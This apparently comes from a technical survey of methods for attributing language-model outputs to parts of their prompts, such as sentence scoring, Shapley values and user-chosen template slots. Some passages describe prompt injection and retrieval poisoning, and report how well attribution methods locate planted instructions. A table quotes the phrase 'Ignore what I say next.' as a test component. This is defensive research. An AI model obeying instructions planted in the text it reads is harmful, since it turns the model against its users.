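The main tests used Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on news summaries and two kinds of question answering. In one dataset, the context is a Wikipedia article with 166 sentences on average and as many as 872. The tests measured how far the response's probability fell when each method's top-scoring sentences were removed, and how well its scores predicted the effect of new random deletions. With 32 runs, *ContextCite* matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradient scores, attention weights and a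 measure of similarity in meaning. Attention weights came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. The same 32 runs can score the context for any sentence in the response, so explaining a whole answer takes little more computation than explaining one sentence.

Finding planted instructions was a more practical test. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a text that the model will read. The paper gives a summary figure of more than 95 per cent for how often the planted text had the highest score, but the rate varied with the attack:

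| Model and attack | Successful attacks tested | Planted text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, optimised attack | 91 | 99% |
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten attack | 20 | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimised attack | 22 | 85% |

In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and the top score went to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the top-scoring sentence was the real cause of the refusal.

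These scores identify sentences that caused the response, which may not be the sentences that support it. A model that learned a fact in training may not use a sentence that states it, and that sentence then scores near zero. A sentence that the model misinterprets can score highly even though it contradicts the answer.

### Refining the important sentences

A sentence score does not show which words in the sentence mattered. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, proposed a compromise called MExGen, which looks for finer units only where they seem likely to matter:

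1. Split the text into sentences, and mark any parts that need no score, such as the label "Context:".
2. Score the sentences by perturbing them.
3. Choose the few highest-scoring sentences, and split them into phrases or words.
4. Score the new list of units, in which the other sentences are still whole.

To find phrases, MExGen parses each sentence into a dependency tree and cuts the tree into branches below a maximum length. It then rejoins some of the shortest pieces.

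Suppose an analyst scores each sentence of the 20-sentence text, then splits three of the sentences into five phrases each and scores the text again. The second round has 17 sentences and 15 phrases, or 32 units. At ten perturbations per unit, the two rounds take 520 runs, compared with 5,000 for scoring all 500 tokens.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using ten perturbed texts per unit for C-LIME, their version of LIME. C-LIME also perturbs only a few units at once, so every perturbed text stays close to the original. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values but perturbs only units within a fixed distance of the one it is scoring. This avoids many model runs, but it can miss an interaction between a question and a passage several pages earlier.

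*ContextCite* does the opposite and deletes about half of the context every time. The size of the deletions affects what the scores mean, as LIME's weighting does. When either Dave's city or his job is enough to predict golf, large deletions split the credit between the two facts, while a low limit pushes both scores towards zero. The low limit is better for measuring the effect of a small edit, and larger deletions are better for finding every possible source of an answer.

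MExGen also works with models that return text but no probabilities, as many commercial services do. It needs a number to measure, so it uses what Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer, a function that turns the output into a number:

| Scalarizer | What it measures | What the model must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log probability of the original output's tokens, given the perturbed input | Probabilities |
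| Sim | Similarity between two vectors that represent the original and new outputs | Text |
| BERT | Similarity between the two outputs' tokens, as represented by BERT | Text |
| BART | How probable a second model, BART, finds the original output after reading the new one | Text |
| SUMM | Much the same as BART, with a second model trained to write summaries | Text |
| Log NLI | How strongly one output implies the other, according to a model trained to judge this | Text |

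Scalarizers that use only the output text can miss a change in the model's confidence. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "golf" from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always outputs its most likely word will still output "golf", and the sentence will score zero. Log Prob would detect the change. Text-only scalarizers also depend on a second model, which can be wrong about whether two outputs mean the same thing. Even so, some of them gave explanations close to those from Log Prob.

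### Searching long contexts

Even whole sentences can take too long to score one by one when a context has hundreds of them. *AttriBoT* speeds up leave-one-out by scoring paragraphs first. It removes each paragraph in turn, joins the highest-scoring ones into a shorter context, and then removes their sentences one at a time. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, plain leave-one-out takes 51 runs. If *AttriBoT* keeps two paragraphs, it takes 11 runs on the full text and 11 on a text one fifth as long.

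This works only if an important sentence gives its paragraph a high score. For Llama 3.1 70B on a question-answering dataset, paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of their sentences' scores. The system also saves time by reusing the model's calculations for the text before each deletion, which don't change, and by using a smaller model. With all these shortcuts, it can run more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out.

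A smaller model can be used in place of a larger one only if both rely on the same sentences. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found weaker agreement when they removed sentences from true-or-false questions and compared eleven models. The median *r*² (the square of the correlation) over all pairs of models was 0.45. For two sizes of Qwen 2.5 it was 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75. For single words, the median *r*² was 0.17.

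One model can replace another more safely when the evidence is concentrated in one sentence. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage would most influence GPT-4o. It was right 82 per cent of the time for the third of prompts in which a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47 per cent for the others. An analyst can therefore use the smaller model's scores as a rough guide to when to trust its predictions.

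*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a different search, in which the analyst chooses *K*, the number of passages to find. The method divides the context into somewhat more than *K* equal groups, scores each group, keeps the best *K*, cuts those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and *K* = 5, it starts with 8 groups of 25, takes six rounds and scores at most 58 groups. Doubling the context adds only about one round. The groups don't follow paragraph boundaries, because they only guide the search and the reader never sees their scores.

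TracLLM can score the groups with Shapley values, estimated by adding the groups in random orders, but it averages only each group's largest contributions, for example the top 20 per cent. Suppose one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob, another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Whichever passage is added first contributes little, and the second completes the argument. An ordinary average would lower each passage's score by including the orders in which it came first.

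Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of attack. In one, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words, which they cut into 100-word passages. In the other, they planted false texts in a database from which the model received 50 texts per question. Precision is the share of the returned passages that were malicious.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false texts | Seconds |
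|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| *ContextCite*, 500 deletion patterns | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Giving the model each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |

When an instruction is repeated, leave-one-out fails because the other copies still work after one is deleted. Repetition is also a problem for *ContextCite*, which deletes each passage with probability one half. If five passages each contain a copy of the instruction, all five are deleted in only 1 of 32 patterns on average, so very few patterns show what happens without it.

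In the last row, giving the model one passage at a time was as precise as TracLLM on planted instructions and nearly as precise on false texts, and it took about one hundredth of the time. In these attacks a single passage is usually enough to produce the wrong answer, so a more elaborate search adds little. TracLLM's advantage should be larger when the answer depends on several passages, as in the Alice and Charlie example, where neither passage is enough by itself.

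### Explaining closed models without querying them

All these methods run the model again for every explanation, which is expensive when a company charges for each query. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* moves this work into a training stage. Its method, ESCI, collects prompts and the model's responses, turns every sentence into a vector, and then trains two networks.

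The first network gives each pair of prompt and response a number called its energy, which should be low when the two belong together. It learns by comparing real pairs with false ones, such as part of a response paired with part of another prompt. A version that learned only to recognise the model's style preferred the true source of a sentence to a distractor on the same topic 57 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mismatched parts raised this to 95 per cent.

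The second network selects the prompt sentences that matter for a target sentence in the response. It learns to minimise

$$E(\text{selected},\, \text{target}) - E(\text{unselected},\, \text{target}) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where *E* is the energy and *m* is the list of selection weights. In other words, the selected sentences should fit the target, the unselected ones should not, and the selection should be short.

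Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the model, and later explanations take none. The paper's version of LIME uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so by the paper's calculation LIME reaches the same total after 20 prompts. This comparison favors ESCI, since at C-LIME's ten perturbations per unit, a 15-sentence prompt would take 150 queries, and LIME would reach 20,000 only after about 133 prompts.

To test the explanations, the researchers gave the model only the selected sentences, then only the unselected ones, and measured how strongly each new output implied the target. The difference should be large. They used prompts that listed facts about a person and asked for a biography:

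| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using only the model's text | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Asking the model to explain itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI came close to LIME without new queries, but asking Gemma directly worked better than either. ESCI never perturbs the prompt it is explaining. It learns which prompt sentences usually go with which responses, so it can't show whether the model used a fact from this prompt or had learned it in training. An analyst also has to retrain ESCI for a new model or a very different task.

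### Sentences in a model's own reasoning

Many recent models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and this text also affects the answer. *ContextCite* shows why scoring the prompt alone can be misleading. If a response says that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the method may find no source for his age in the context, because the model can work it out from the birth year it has just written. The graphs that Walker and Ewetz build from sentence scores are one way to trace such indirect effects.

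Bogdan, Macar and colleagues argue in *Thought Anchors* (2025) that the sentence is a good unit for studying reasoning. In one of their methods, they have the model continue its reasoning 100 times from a given point. They compare the final answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a sentence with a different meaning, and count the original sentence as influential if the answers differ. The most influential sentences were typically those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

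Deleting a sentence and keeping the rest may not remove its effect, because later sentences often repeat or build on it. Letting the model write a new continuation avoids this problem but requires far more computation. Reasoning with 100 sentences would need about 10,000 continuations.

### What a sentence score can miss

Only some of the words in a sentence may affect a model's answer. In one example from *ContextCite*, Llama 3 8B reads a report of an American football game and answers that nobody scored in the third quarter. The relevant sentence begins "After a scoreless third quarter" and then describes how Chicago tied the game in the fourth. When the method scores individual words, one word in the opening phrase gets 14.1, and no word in the rest of the sentence gets more than 1. A single score for the whole sentence would highlight the touchdown as much as the opening phrase, which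 is where the answer came from.

Refining the sentence afterwards solves this only if the sentence has a high score. Suppose one phrase raises the log probability of an answer by 2 and another in the same sentence lowers it by 1.9. The sentence scores about 0.1, so MExGen leaves it whole and the reader never learns about either phrase. Two sentences in a paragraph can cancel each other in the same way. The correlation of 0.97 in *AttriBoT* doesn't rule this out, because their sum and the paragraph's score would both be close to zero.

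Repetition can also mislead the search. When two paragraphs each give the answer, leave-one-out scores both near zero, as it did for Dave's city and job, so a search that starts with leave-one-out could discard both paragraphs and never test the sentences inside them.

Shapley values solve the problem of repetition but not of cancellation. Wang and colleagues prove that their search finds every responsible passage if the model gives the answer only when all of these passages are present, or if it gives the answer whenever at least one of them is. The search must also return at least as many passages as there are responsible ones. In both cases no passage makes the answer less likely, so the proof does not cover texts that contain evidence both for and against the answer.

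### Instructions and evidence

A prompt can contain both evidence and instructions. Deleting a sentence of evidence tests whether the model's answer depends on it, but deleting an instruction can change the task itself. This makes the attribution scores of the two sentences hard to compare, even on the same scale.

The prompts that Chlenski and colleagues used have three parts: a system prompt that sets out the task, a passage, and a true-or-false question. The system prompt includes the instruction to "respond only with 'true' or 'false'". For each deleted sentence, they measured the attribution, which is the change in how strongly the model favours "true" over "false". In the models whose internals they could inspect, they also measured how far the final internal vector moved. The table gives median *r*² values:

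| Comparison between two models | All sentences | Passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in one model and in the other | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| The same, after shuffling sentences with the same role and position | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Distance moved in one model and size of the attribution in the other | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The shuffling removes any connection to a particular sentence's content. Over whole prompts, most of the agreement between models remains after shuffling, so it comes largely from the models responding similarly to any sentence in a given role and position. Within the passage, almost none remains, so nearly all the agreement there comes from the content of the sentences.

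Chlenski and colleagues attribute the low figure in the bottom row to the system prompt. Deleting one of the prompt's sentences can change the internal vector a lot without changing the choice between "true" and "false" as much. For example, if the deleted sentence told the model to answer in one word, the model might begin with an explanation instead, which would change its next token but might not change which answer it favours.

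Deleting the question moves both models away from whatever answer they gave, so its score mostly reflects the presence of a question. Readers therefore learn little about the evidence from seeing it ranked above a passage sentence.

An analyst can avoid some of these comparisons by scoring only the evidence. *ContextCite* keeps the question fixed, and MExGen lets the user exclude any part of the prompt. But this requires knowing in advance which sentences are instructions. A prompt injection attack hides an instruction among the evidence, and that instruction's high score reflects a change in the model's task.

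## The case for units chosen by the analyst

Tokenizers, parsers and sentence splitters divide a prompt without regard to what the analyst wants to know. But people usually use attribution to answer a particular question. An employer checking a model for bias wants to know whether an applicant's name changed the decision. A developer with four worked examples in a prompt wants to know which one to drop. These questions already determine the unit, so the analyst should mark the parts that matter, such as a name, a city, a job or a worked example, and leave the rest of the text alone.

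The analyst should also supply a sensible alternative for each part. Deleting the city from the Palm Coast prompt leaves "Dave lives in , FL and is a lawyer", which is malformed. Replacing the city with another one keeps the sentence normal and lets the analyst ask what the model would write if Dave lived somewhere else.

### Five slots in Captum

Captum's template input lets the user choose the units. The user writes a prompt with slots, such as `{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include`, and lists the values that fill them: "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His". The user can also list a baseline for each slot, such as "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her", which the library inserts when the original value is absent. By default, the library deletes absent values instead, and Captum's tutorial warns that the prompt then loses its subject whenever the name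 is absent.

Miglani and colleagues published Shapley values for the five slots, with "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" as the target. For these scores they gave each slot several possible replacements instead of one:

| Slot | Replacements | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | Sarah, John | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | Seattle, Boston | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | WA, MA | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
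| lawyer | doctor, engineer, teacher, technician, plumber | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | Her, His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

By default, Captum's scores are changes in log probability, so a score of 1.08 means that "Palm Coast" makes golfing about 2.9 times as likely as the replacement cities do. The five golfing scores add up to 3.13, so golfing is roughly 23 times as likely with Dave's details as with typical replacements. The city contributes the most and the job comes second, so both Palm Coast and the law firm led the model to mention golf.

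A table like this needs a separate score for each part of the response. Captum's reference page *LLM Attribution Classes* notes that LIME and Kernel SHAP (the regression that estimates Shapley values) score only the response as a whole. An analyst who wants separate scores for golfing and cooking has to use leave-one-out or Shapley values.

### Palm Coast rather than Seattle

Every score in the hiking column is negative, even though Llama 2 did write "hiking" when it continued this prompt in the tutorial. The negative scores mean that the model assigns hiking a lower probability for Dave than for someone with the replacement details, not that hiking is unlikely for him. Seattle is close to mountains, while Palm Coast is on a flat stretch of the Florida coast.

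Some invented probabilities show how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the model gives golf a probability of 0.20 for "Palm Coast, FL", and the analyst treats the city and state as one slot:

| What replaces "Palm Coast, FL" | Probability of golf | Score for "Palm Coast, FL" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| "Seattle, WA" | 0.04 | 1.61 |
| "Scottsdale, AZ", a golf resort | 0.25 | −0.22 |

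The model associates Palm Coast with golf more strongly than Seattle but less strongly than Scottsdale. For leave-one-out, changing the baseline from *b* to *b′* adds *v*(*b*) − *v*(*b′*) to the score, regardless of the original text. This shift can be large enough to reverse the sign of Palm Coast's score.

One remedy is to sample the baselines from a list and average the scores. Captum's tutorial lists four pairs of name and pronoun, two places and five jobs, for 40 combinations, and averages over three trials. The score then depends less on any single replacement, but it still measures a contrast, now with the average of the list. If the list contained only Seattle and Scottsdale, Palm Coast would score 0.69, and the average would not show that one comparison is positive and the other negative.

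The list also affects what an analyst can learn about bias from a score. Miglani and colleagues point out that "Dave" and "His" raise the probability of golfing and lower that of cooking, and they call such associations potentially biased. But one of their two replacement pairs is "John" and "His", so half of the comparisons don't change Dave's gender. An analyst should use only women's names to measure the effect of gender, or only men's names to measure the effect of this particular name.

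### Slots that depend on each other

Even if each slot has a sensible baseline, changing slots separately can make the prompt inconsistent. If only the city changes, Dave lives in "Seattle, FL". If only the name changes, a sentence about Sarah is followed by "His personal interests". With one baseline per slot, leave-one-out creates five altered prompts, and only the one that changes the job keeps the city matched to the state and the name matched to the pronoun. Exact Shapley values use all 32 combinations of the five slots, and only 8 of these keep both matches.

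Captum therefore lets the user mask slots together by giving them the same group number. The city and state share one number, and the name and pronoun share another. Captum's *Utilities*, another reference page, explains that slots with the same number count as a single feature, so the library always changes them together and gives them one score. This leaves three units, for the person, the place and the job, and their eight combinations are exactly the eight consistent prompts.

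The published scores came from code without this grouping. The code paired "Sarah" with "Her" in its list of replacements, but the pair matches only when both original words are replaced, so "Sarah" can still appear with the original "His". The code also chose the city and state separately, so it could produce "Seattle, MA". The separate scores for "Palm Coast" and "FL" are therefore based partly on places that don't exist.

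Grouping solves this problem but doesn't measure the effects of the city and the state separately. An analyst who needs separate effects can choose a different baseline. Replacing Palm Coast with Tallahassee, another city in Florida, measures the effect of the city without creating an impossible place.

### Worked examples as units

A slot can also hold a longer piece of text. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to label a film review as positive or negative. The review praised the film's "captivating plot", so the right answer was "Positive". They placed four labelled examples before it and scored each example as one unit:

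| Example | Label | Shapley value for "Positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie was ok, the actors weren't great" | Negative | −0.04 |
| "I loved it, it was an amazing story!" | Positive | −0.28 |
| "Total waste of time!!" | Negative | −0.21 |
| "Won't recommend" | Negative | −0.04 |

All four examples made the right answer less likely, and the only positive example lowered its probability the most. Together they reduced the log probability by 0.56, leaving the answer 57 per cent as likely as it was without examples. Token scores would have made this hard to see, and a developer, who can keep or drop a whole example, has little use for a score on the word "story".

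Miglani and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. The three negative labels might push the model towards "Negative", but this does not explain the score of the positive example. Another possible cause is the template sentence "Here are some examples of movie reviews and classification", which their code adds whenever at least one example is present. Shapley values divide the effect of that sentence equally among the four examples. If the sentence alone lowered the log probability by 0.16, each example's score would fall by 0.04, enough to account for two of the four scores but not for the larger ones.

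Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, studied worked examples more systematically. They asked two models to complete "3+2=" and varied what came before it. One slot held one of seven short texts, mostly instructions, or nothing. Ten more slots each held a worked sum or nothing, and five of the sums were wrong. They ran all 8,192 combinations and fitted a linear regression to the probability of "5", divided by its probability for the question alone. These are some of the coefficients:

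| Component | Mistral 7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.05 | −3.06 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | 0.07 | −2.93 |
| "0+1=1" | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| "2+3=5" | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| "4+3=5" (wrong) | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| "1+3=2" (wrong) | −0.45 | −0.75 |

Wrong examples hurt both models. Correct examples usually helped, but "0+1=1" slightly lowered Mistral's confidence in the right answer. Of the wrong sums, the one ending in "5" hurt both models least, so an example may affect the answer partly by repeating it, whether or not the arithmetic is right.

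The regression gives each instruction its own coefficient, so contrasts in opposite directions don't cancel out in an average. But the scores still depend on the target. "Pretend you're a math expert" almost eliminated GPT-OSS-20B's preference for "5" as the next token, perhaps only because the model started with a sentence before giving the answer.

### Selecting concepts by rule

Filling in a template for every prompt takes work. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, propose a method called ConceptX that selects the units by rule and leaves the analyst to choose what to explain:

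1. A parser finds the content words in the prompt, such as nouns and verbs.
2. The method looks up each word in ConceptNet, a large database of relations between concepts, and keeps the words with the most connections.
3. It makes altered prompts in which some of these words are absent. It can delete an absent word, replace it with a neutral word proposed by GPT-4o mini, or replace it with its opposite.
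4. The model answers each altered prompt. The method turns each answer into a vector and measures how similar it is to the vector of a target text.
5. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent.

The target can be the model's original answer, a reference text or a single word that names an aspect of interest. With "woman" as the target, the scores show which words in the prompt move the answer closer to that idea. An analyst can thus study a theme that runs through a whole answer, which the log probability of one fixed response does not measure directly.

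Amara and colleagues tested this on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and were meant to prompt stereotyped answers. On each of three models, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases. TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for tokens, did so in fewer than 10 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the choice of units, because TokenSHAP also ranks words such as "You" and "are", while ConceptX excludes most of the other words in advance.

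ConceptX ignores function words, including "not" and "without", so it can miss words that affect the prediction. Amara and colleagues removed the top-scoring word from film reviews and measured how far the predicted sentiment moved. For Gemma 3 4B, the average change was 0.33 with TokenSHAP and at most 0.30 with ConceptX. For Mistral 7B, ConceptX did slightly better, at 0.25 against 0.24. They suggest that Gemma relies more on function words. If so, the best rule for choosing units depends on the model, and an analyst may not know beforehand which rule suits it.

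### When the answers vary

ConceptX compares written answers, which most services sample at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This randomness affects the guarantees behind Shapley values, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which guarantees still hold. Its method assumes that someone has already chosen the units. In the paper's experiment, the units are a patient's symptoms, and GPT-4.1 mini has to name the most likely disease.

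Take two symptoms, fever and cough. Their Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{fever}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{cough})\bigr]$$

$$\phi_{\text{cough}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{cough}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{fever})\bigr]$$

When we add them, *v*(fever) and *v*(cough) cancel, and the total is *v*(both) − *v*(∅), as the efficiency axiom requires. But if the method runs the model again each time a value appears, *v*(fever) might be 0.6 in the first line and 0.5 in the second. The two values of *v*(fever) then no longer cancel, and the total is 0.05 too high.

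Naudot and colleagues compared four methods on efficiency and two other axioms. Symmetry requires equal scores for units that contribute equally to every combination, and the null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a unit that never changes the result:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
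| Shapley values within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Storing and reusing the first answer for each combination restores efficiency. It also saves time, since ten symptoms need 1,024 answers instead of 10,240. But the explanation then describes one set of random answers and makes the model look more consistent than it is. The sliding window considers only combinations of neighbouring symptoms, so a symptom's score can depend on its place in the list.

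The "yes" entries are weaker guarantees than they seem, because Naudot and colleagues define the axioms in terms of the answers the method happens to observe. A symptom with no real influence scores zero only if adding it never changes an observed answer, and random variation alone will often change one. Where a service provides probabilities, Captum's default target largely avoids this problem, because the log probability of a fixed response does not involve sampling.

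### Isolating phrases by hand

An analyst may not know which parts of a text matter until they have seen a first explanation. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool for this situation. The user starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and can then select any phrase as a separate unit. CafGa removes units, collects ten answers to each altered prompt, and records how often they meet a condition set by the user, such as containing the word "no". It then estimates Shapley values from these frequencies.

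In their example, GPT-4o mini is asked whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The description mentions that the chef specialises in steak tartare, "the restaurant's signature and only dish". The customer loves steak but wants it well done and won't eat raw meat. The model correctly answers no, and a developer wants to know whether the answer was based on this conflict.

The developer first scores whole sentences. The sentence about tartare and the one about raw meat score highest. This is a good sign, but the tartare sentence also describes the chef's trip to France, so its score doesn't show that the model used the fact that tartare is the only dish. The developer then isolates phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish". These score high, and the explanation's fidelity rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

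CafGa calculates fidelity from two curves. The deletion curve shows how quickly the prediction changes as the tool removes the highest-scoring units, and the insertion curve shows how quickly the prediction returns as the tool adds them to an empty text. Both curves track the percentage of words removed or added, rather than the percentage of units, so that large units gain no advantage. Suppose a five-word phrase in a 20-word sentence determines the answer to a 100-word prompt. The deletion curve changes after 5 per cent of the words are gone if the phrase is a unit, but only after 20 per cent if the units are sentences.

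The higher fidelity therefore suggests that the developer found the words that mattered. The scores show that the answer depends on both facts, but not how the model combined them, so they only partly support Boyle and colleagues' conclusion that the model followed the correct reasoning.

### What the slots leave out

An analyst who scores only chosen slots will miss any effect of the words outside them. When the Captum tutorial applies integrated gradients to every token of the Palm Coast prompt, the highest score goes to "lives". That word belongs to the fixed part of the template, so the analysis with five slots could not have found it. The gradient score may be misleading, since it comes from a different method, but someone who looked only at the slots would not know there was anything to check.

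Analysts can also choose slots and baselines that confirm what they already believe. Someone convinced that Palm Coast explains the golf could choose Anchorage as the baseline and get a large score. Someone looking for gender bias could make the name a slot and leave the job in the fixed text.

Boyle and colleagues included the fidelity curves partly to counter this. If the analyst has isolated an irrelevant phrase, removing it won't change the prediction, and the curve will stay flat. CafGa also divides the whole input into units, so words the analyst did not isolate still receive a score, whereas Captum gives no score to the fixed text.

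The curves are only a partial check. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the check is somewhat circular, because perturbation is used both to produce the scores and to test them, and they question how well the test applies to groups of words. The curves also can't show whether a high score depends on a conveniently chosen baseline. If replacing Palm Coast with Anchorage produces a large score, a curve that uses the same replacement will fall steeply. Testing the chosen slots with a second set of baselines would be more informative.

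### Automatic slots and baselines

Miglani and colleagues hoped that a future version of Captum would need only the prompt and choose the features and baselines itself. The notes for version 0.8.0, in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, list more gradient methods and faster perturbation, but no automatic choice of slots. Other researchers have automated parts of the task.

The first part is finding the slots. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that reads a prompt and returns a list of concepts, each with a name, a value and the exact words that support it. The agent also separates specified concepts from requested ones. The Palm Coast prompt specifies the job as "lawyer" and requests the personal interests. The agent's benchmark has 100 prompts, a third of them with difficulties such as negation or planted instructions.

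*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) also automates the baselines. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, identifies the current value of each and proposes plausible alternatives. It then rewrites the question to change one value or to keep the reader from telling what it was. If a concept appears in several places, the rewrite changes all of them, which is difficult with a fixed template.

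One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. One is asking for help with measurements and the other is checking the oven. The model has to decide who is "generally incompetent", and "Undetermined" is one of the options. The results depended on how they changed the concept of wealth:

- When they removed it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help, though both had almost always answered "Undetermined" before. The mention of wealth had apparently made the models more cautious.
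- When they swapped it, so that the rich man was asking for help, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him. This suggests a bias about wealth.

An analyst who tried only one of these changes would have missed either the caution or the bias. Matton and colleagues measure how much each change shifts the distribution of answers, and average this over the alternatives. The measure is never negative, so opposite effects don't cancel as they can in Captum, but it doesn't show which answer became more likely. For medical questions they used only removals of concepts, because it is hard to say what a small change in a test result should mean.

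Automatic proposals can also find factors that nobody suspected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions but do not appear in the models' stated reasoning. A language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested concepts. The system then created versions of many other applications with more or less of each concept and tested whether the decisions changed. Across seven models, it found known biases such as gender and race, and less expected ones such as Spanish fluency and formality of writing. QwQ-32B accepted 4 percentage points more job applicants when their résumés showed better Spanish.

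This partly answers the objection that analysts find only what they look for, although the search is now limited to what the second model suggests. The method requires many similar inputs, so it can identify a model's general tendencies but cannot explain one answer to Dave's prompt. The results also depend on how each change is worded. The system tested gender in several ways, such as swapping pronouns or first names, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the advantage for women in hiring ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on which change was used.

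Knowing which slots must change together is the hardest part to automate. The agent in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* does not infer relations between the concepts it extracts, so it would list the city and the state without linking them. Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to filter out changes that affect more than the intended concept, but some unlikely combinations remain, such as a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia who belongs to a Hindu community. Such people may well exist, unlike a Seattle in Florida, but the model being tested has probably seen few examples of them, and its decision may partly reflect the unusual combination.

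## Does removing a unit leave text the model can judge?

If an altered text is too strange for the model to handle sensibly, the attribution score reflects the strangeness as well as the missing unit.

Removing a unit can break the tokenization, so that the model receives a token sequence its tokenizer would never produce. It can break the grammar, as in "Dave lives in Coast, FL". It can also leave a grammatical text that is false or incoherent, such as one that puts Seattle in Florida or one whose "he" now refers to the wrong man. The likely faults depend on the unit:

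| Unit | Broken tokenization | Broken grammar | False or incoherent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Yes, inside split words | Usually | Often |
| Word | Rarely in English | Often | Sometimes |
| Phrase | Rarely in English | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Sentence | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Slot, with a replacement | Rarely | Rarely | When linked slots change separately |

In English, removing a whole word rarely changes how the remaining words are tokenized. As Zheng and colleagues explain, byte-pair tokens do not cross the spaces between words, so a word gets the same tokens whatever words are next to it. Chinese has no spaces between words, so when a word is deleted, the characters on either side can merge into a new token.

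### Broken tokenization

Suppose a tokenizer splits "is spending" into "_is", "_sp" and "ending". Dropping "_sp" leaves two tokens that spell "isending". The tokenizer might split that string differently, in which case the model's input would be a non-canonical sequence.

The small tokenizer from the first section, which learned the merges "ug", "un" and "hug", shows how this happens. If its alphabet also includes "r", it splits "shrug" into four tokens. An analyst can remove the "r" in two ways:

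| Change to "shrug" | Text | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | shrug | s, h, r, ug |
| Drop the token "r" | shug | s, h, ug |
| Delete the letter "r" and tokenize again | shug | s, hug |

Removing the token "r" from the sequence "h", "r", "ug" leaves "h" followed by "ug", which the tokenizer would never produce because it always merges them into "hug". Tokenizing the text again gives a canonical sequence, but it also replaces "h" and "ug" with "hug", so the score for "r" includes the effect of that replacement.

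Zheng and colleagues tested how well models read non-canonical tokens. They gave three models tuned to follow instructions the prompts from 20 benchmarks, with each prompt split into randomly chosen smaller tokens or single characters but its text unchanged. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4 per cent of its performance with random tokens.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the average share of performance that each model lost:

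| Model | Tests | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Zheng and colleagues | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zheng and colleagues | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Zheng and colleagues | 26.9% | 38.0% |
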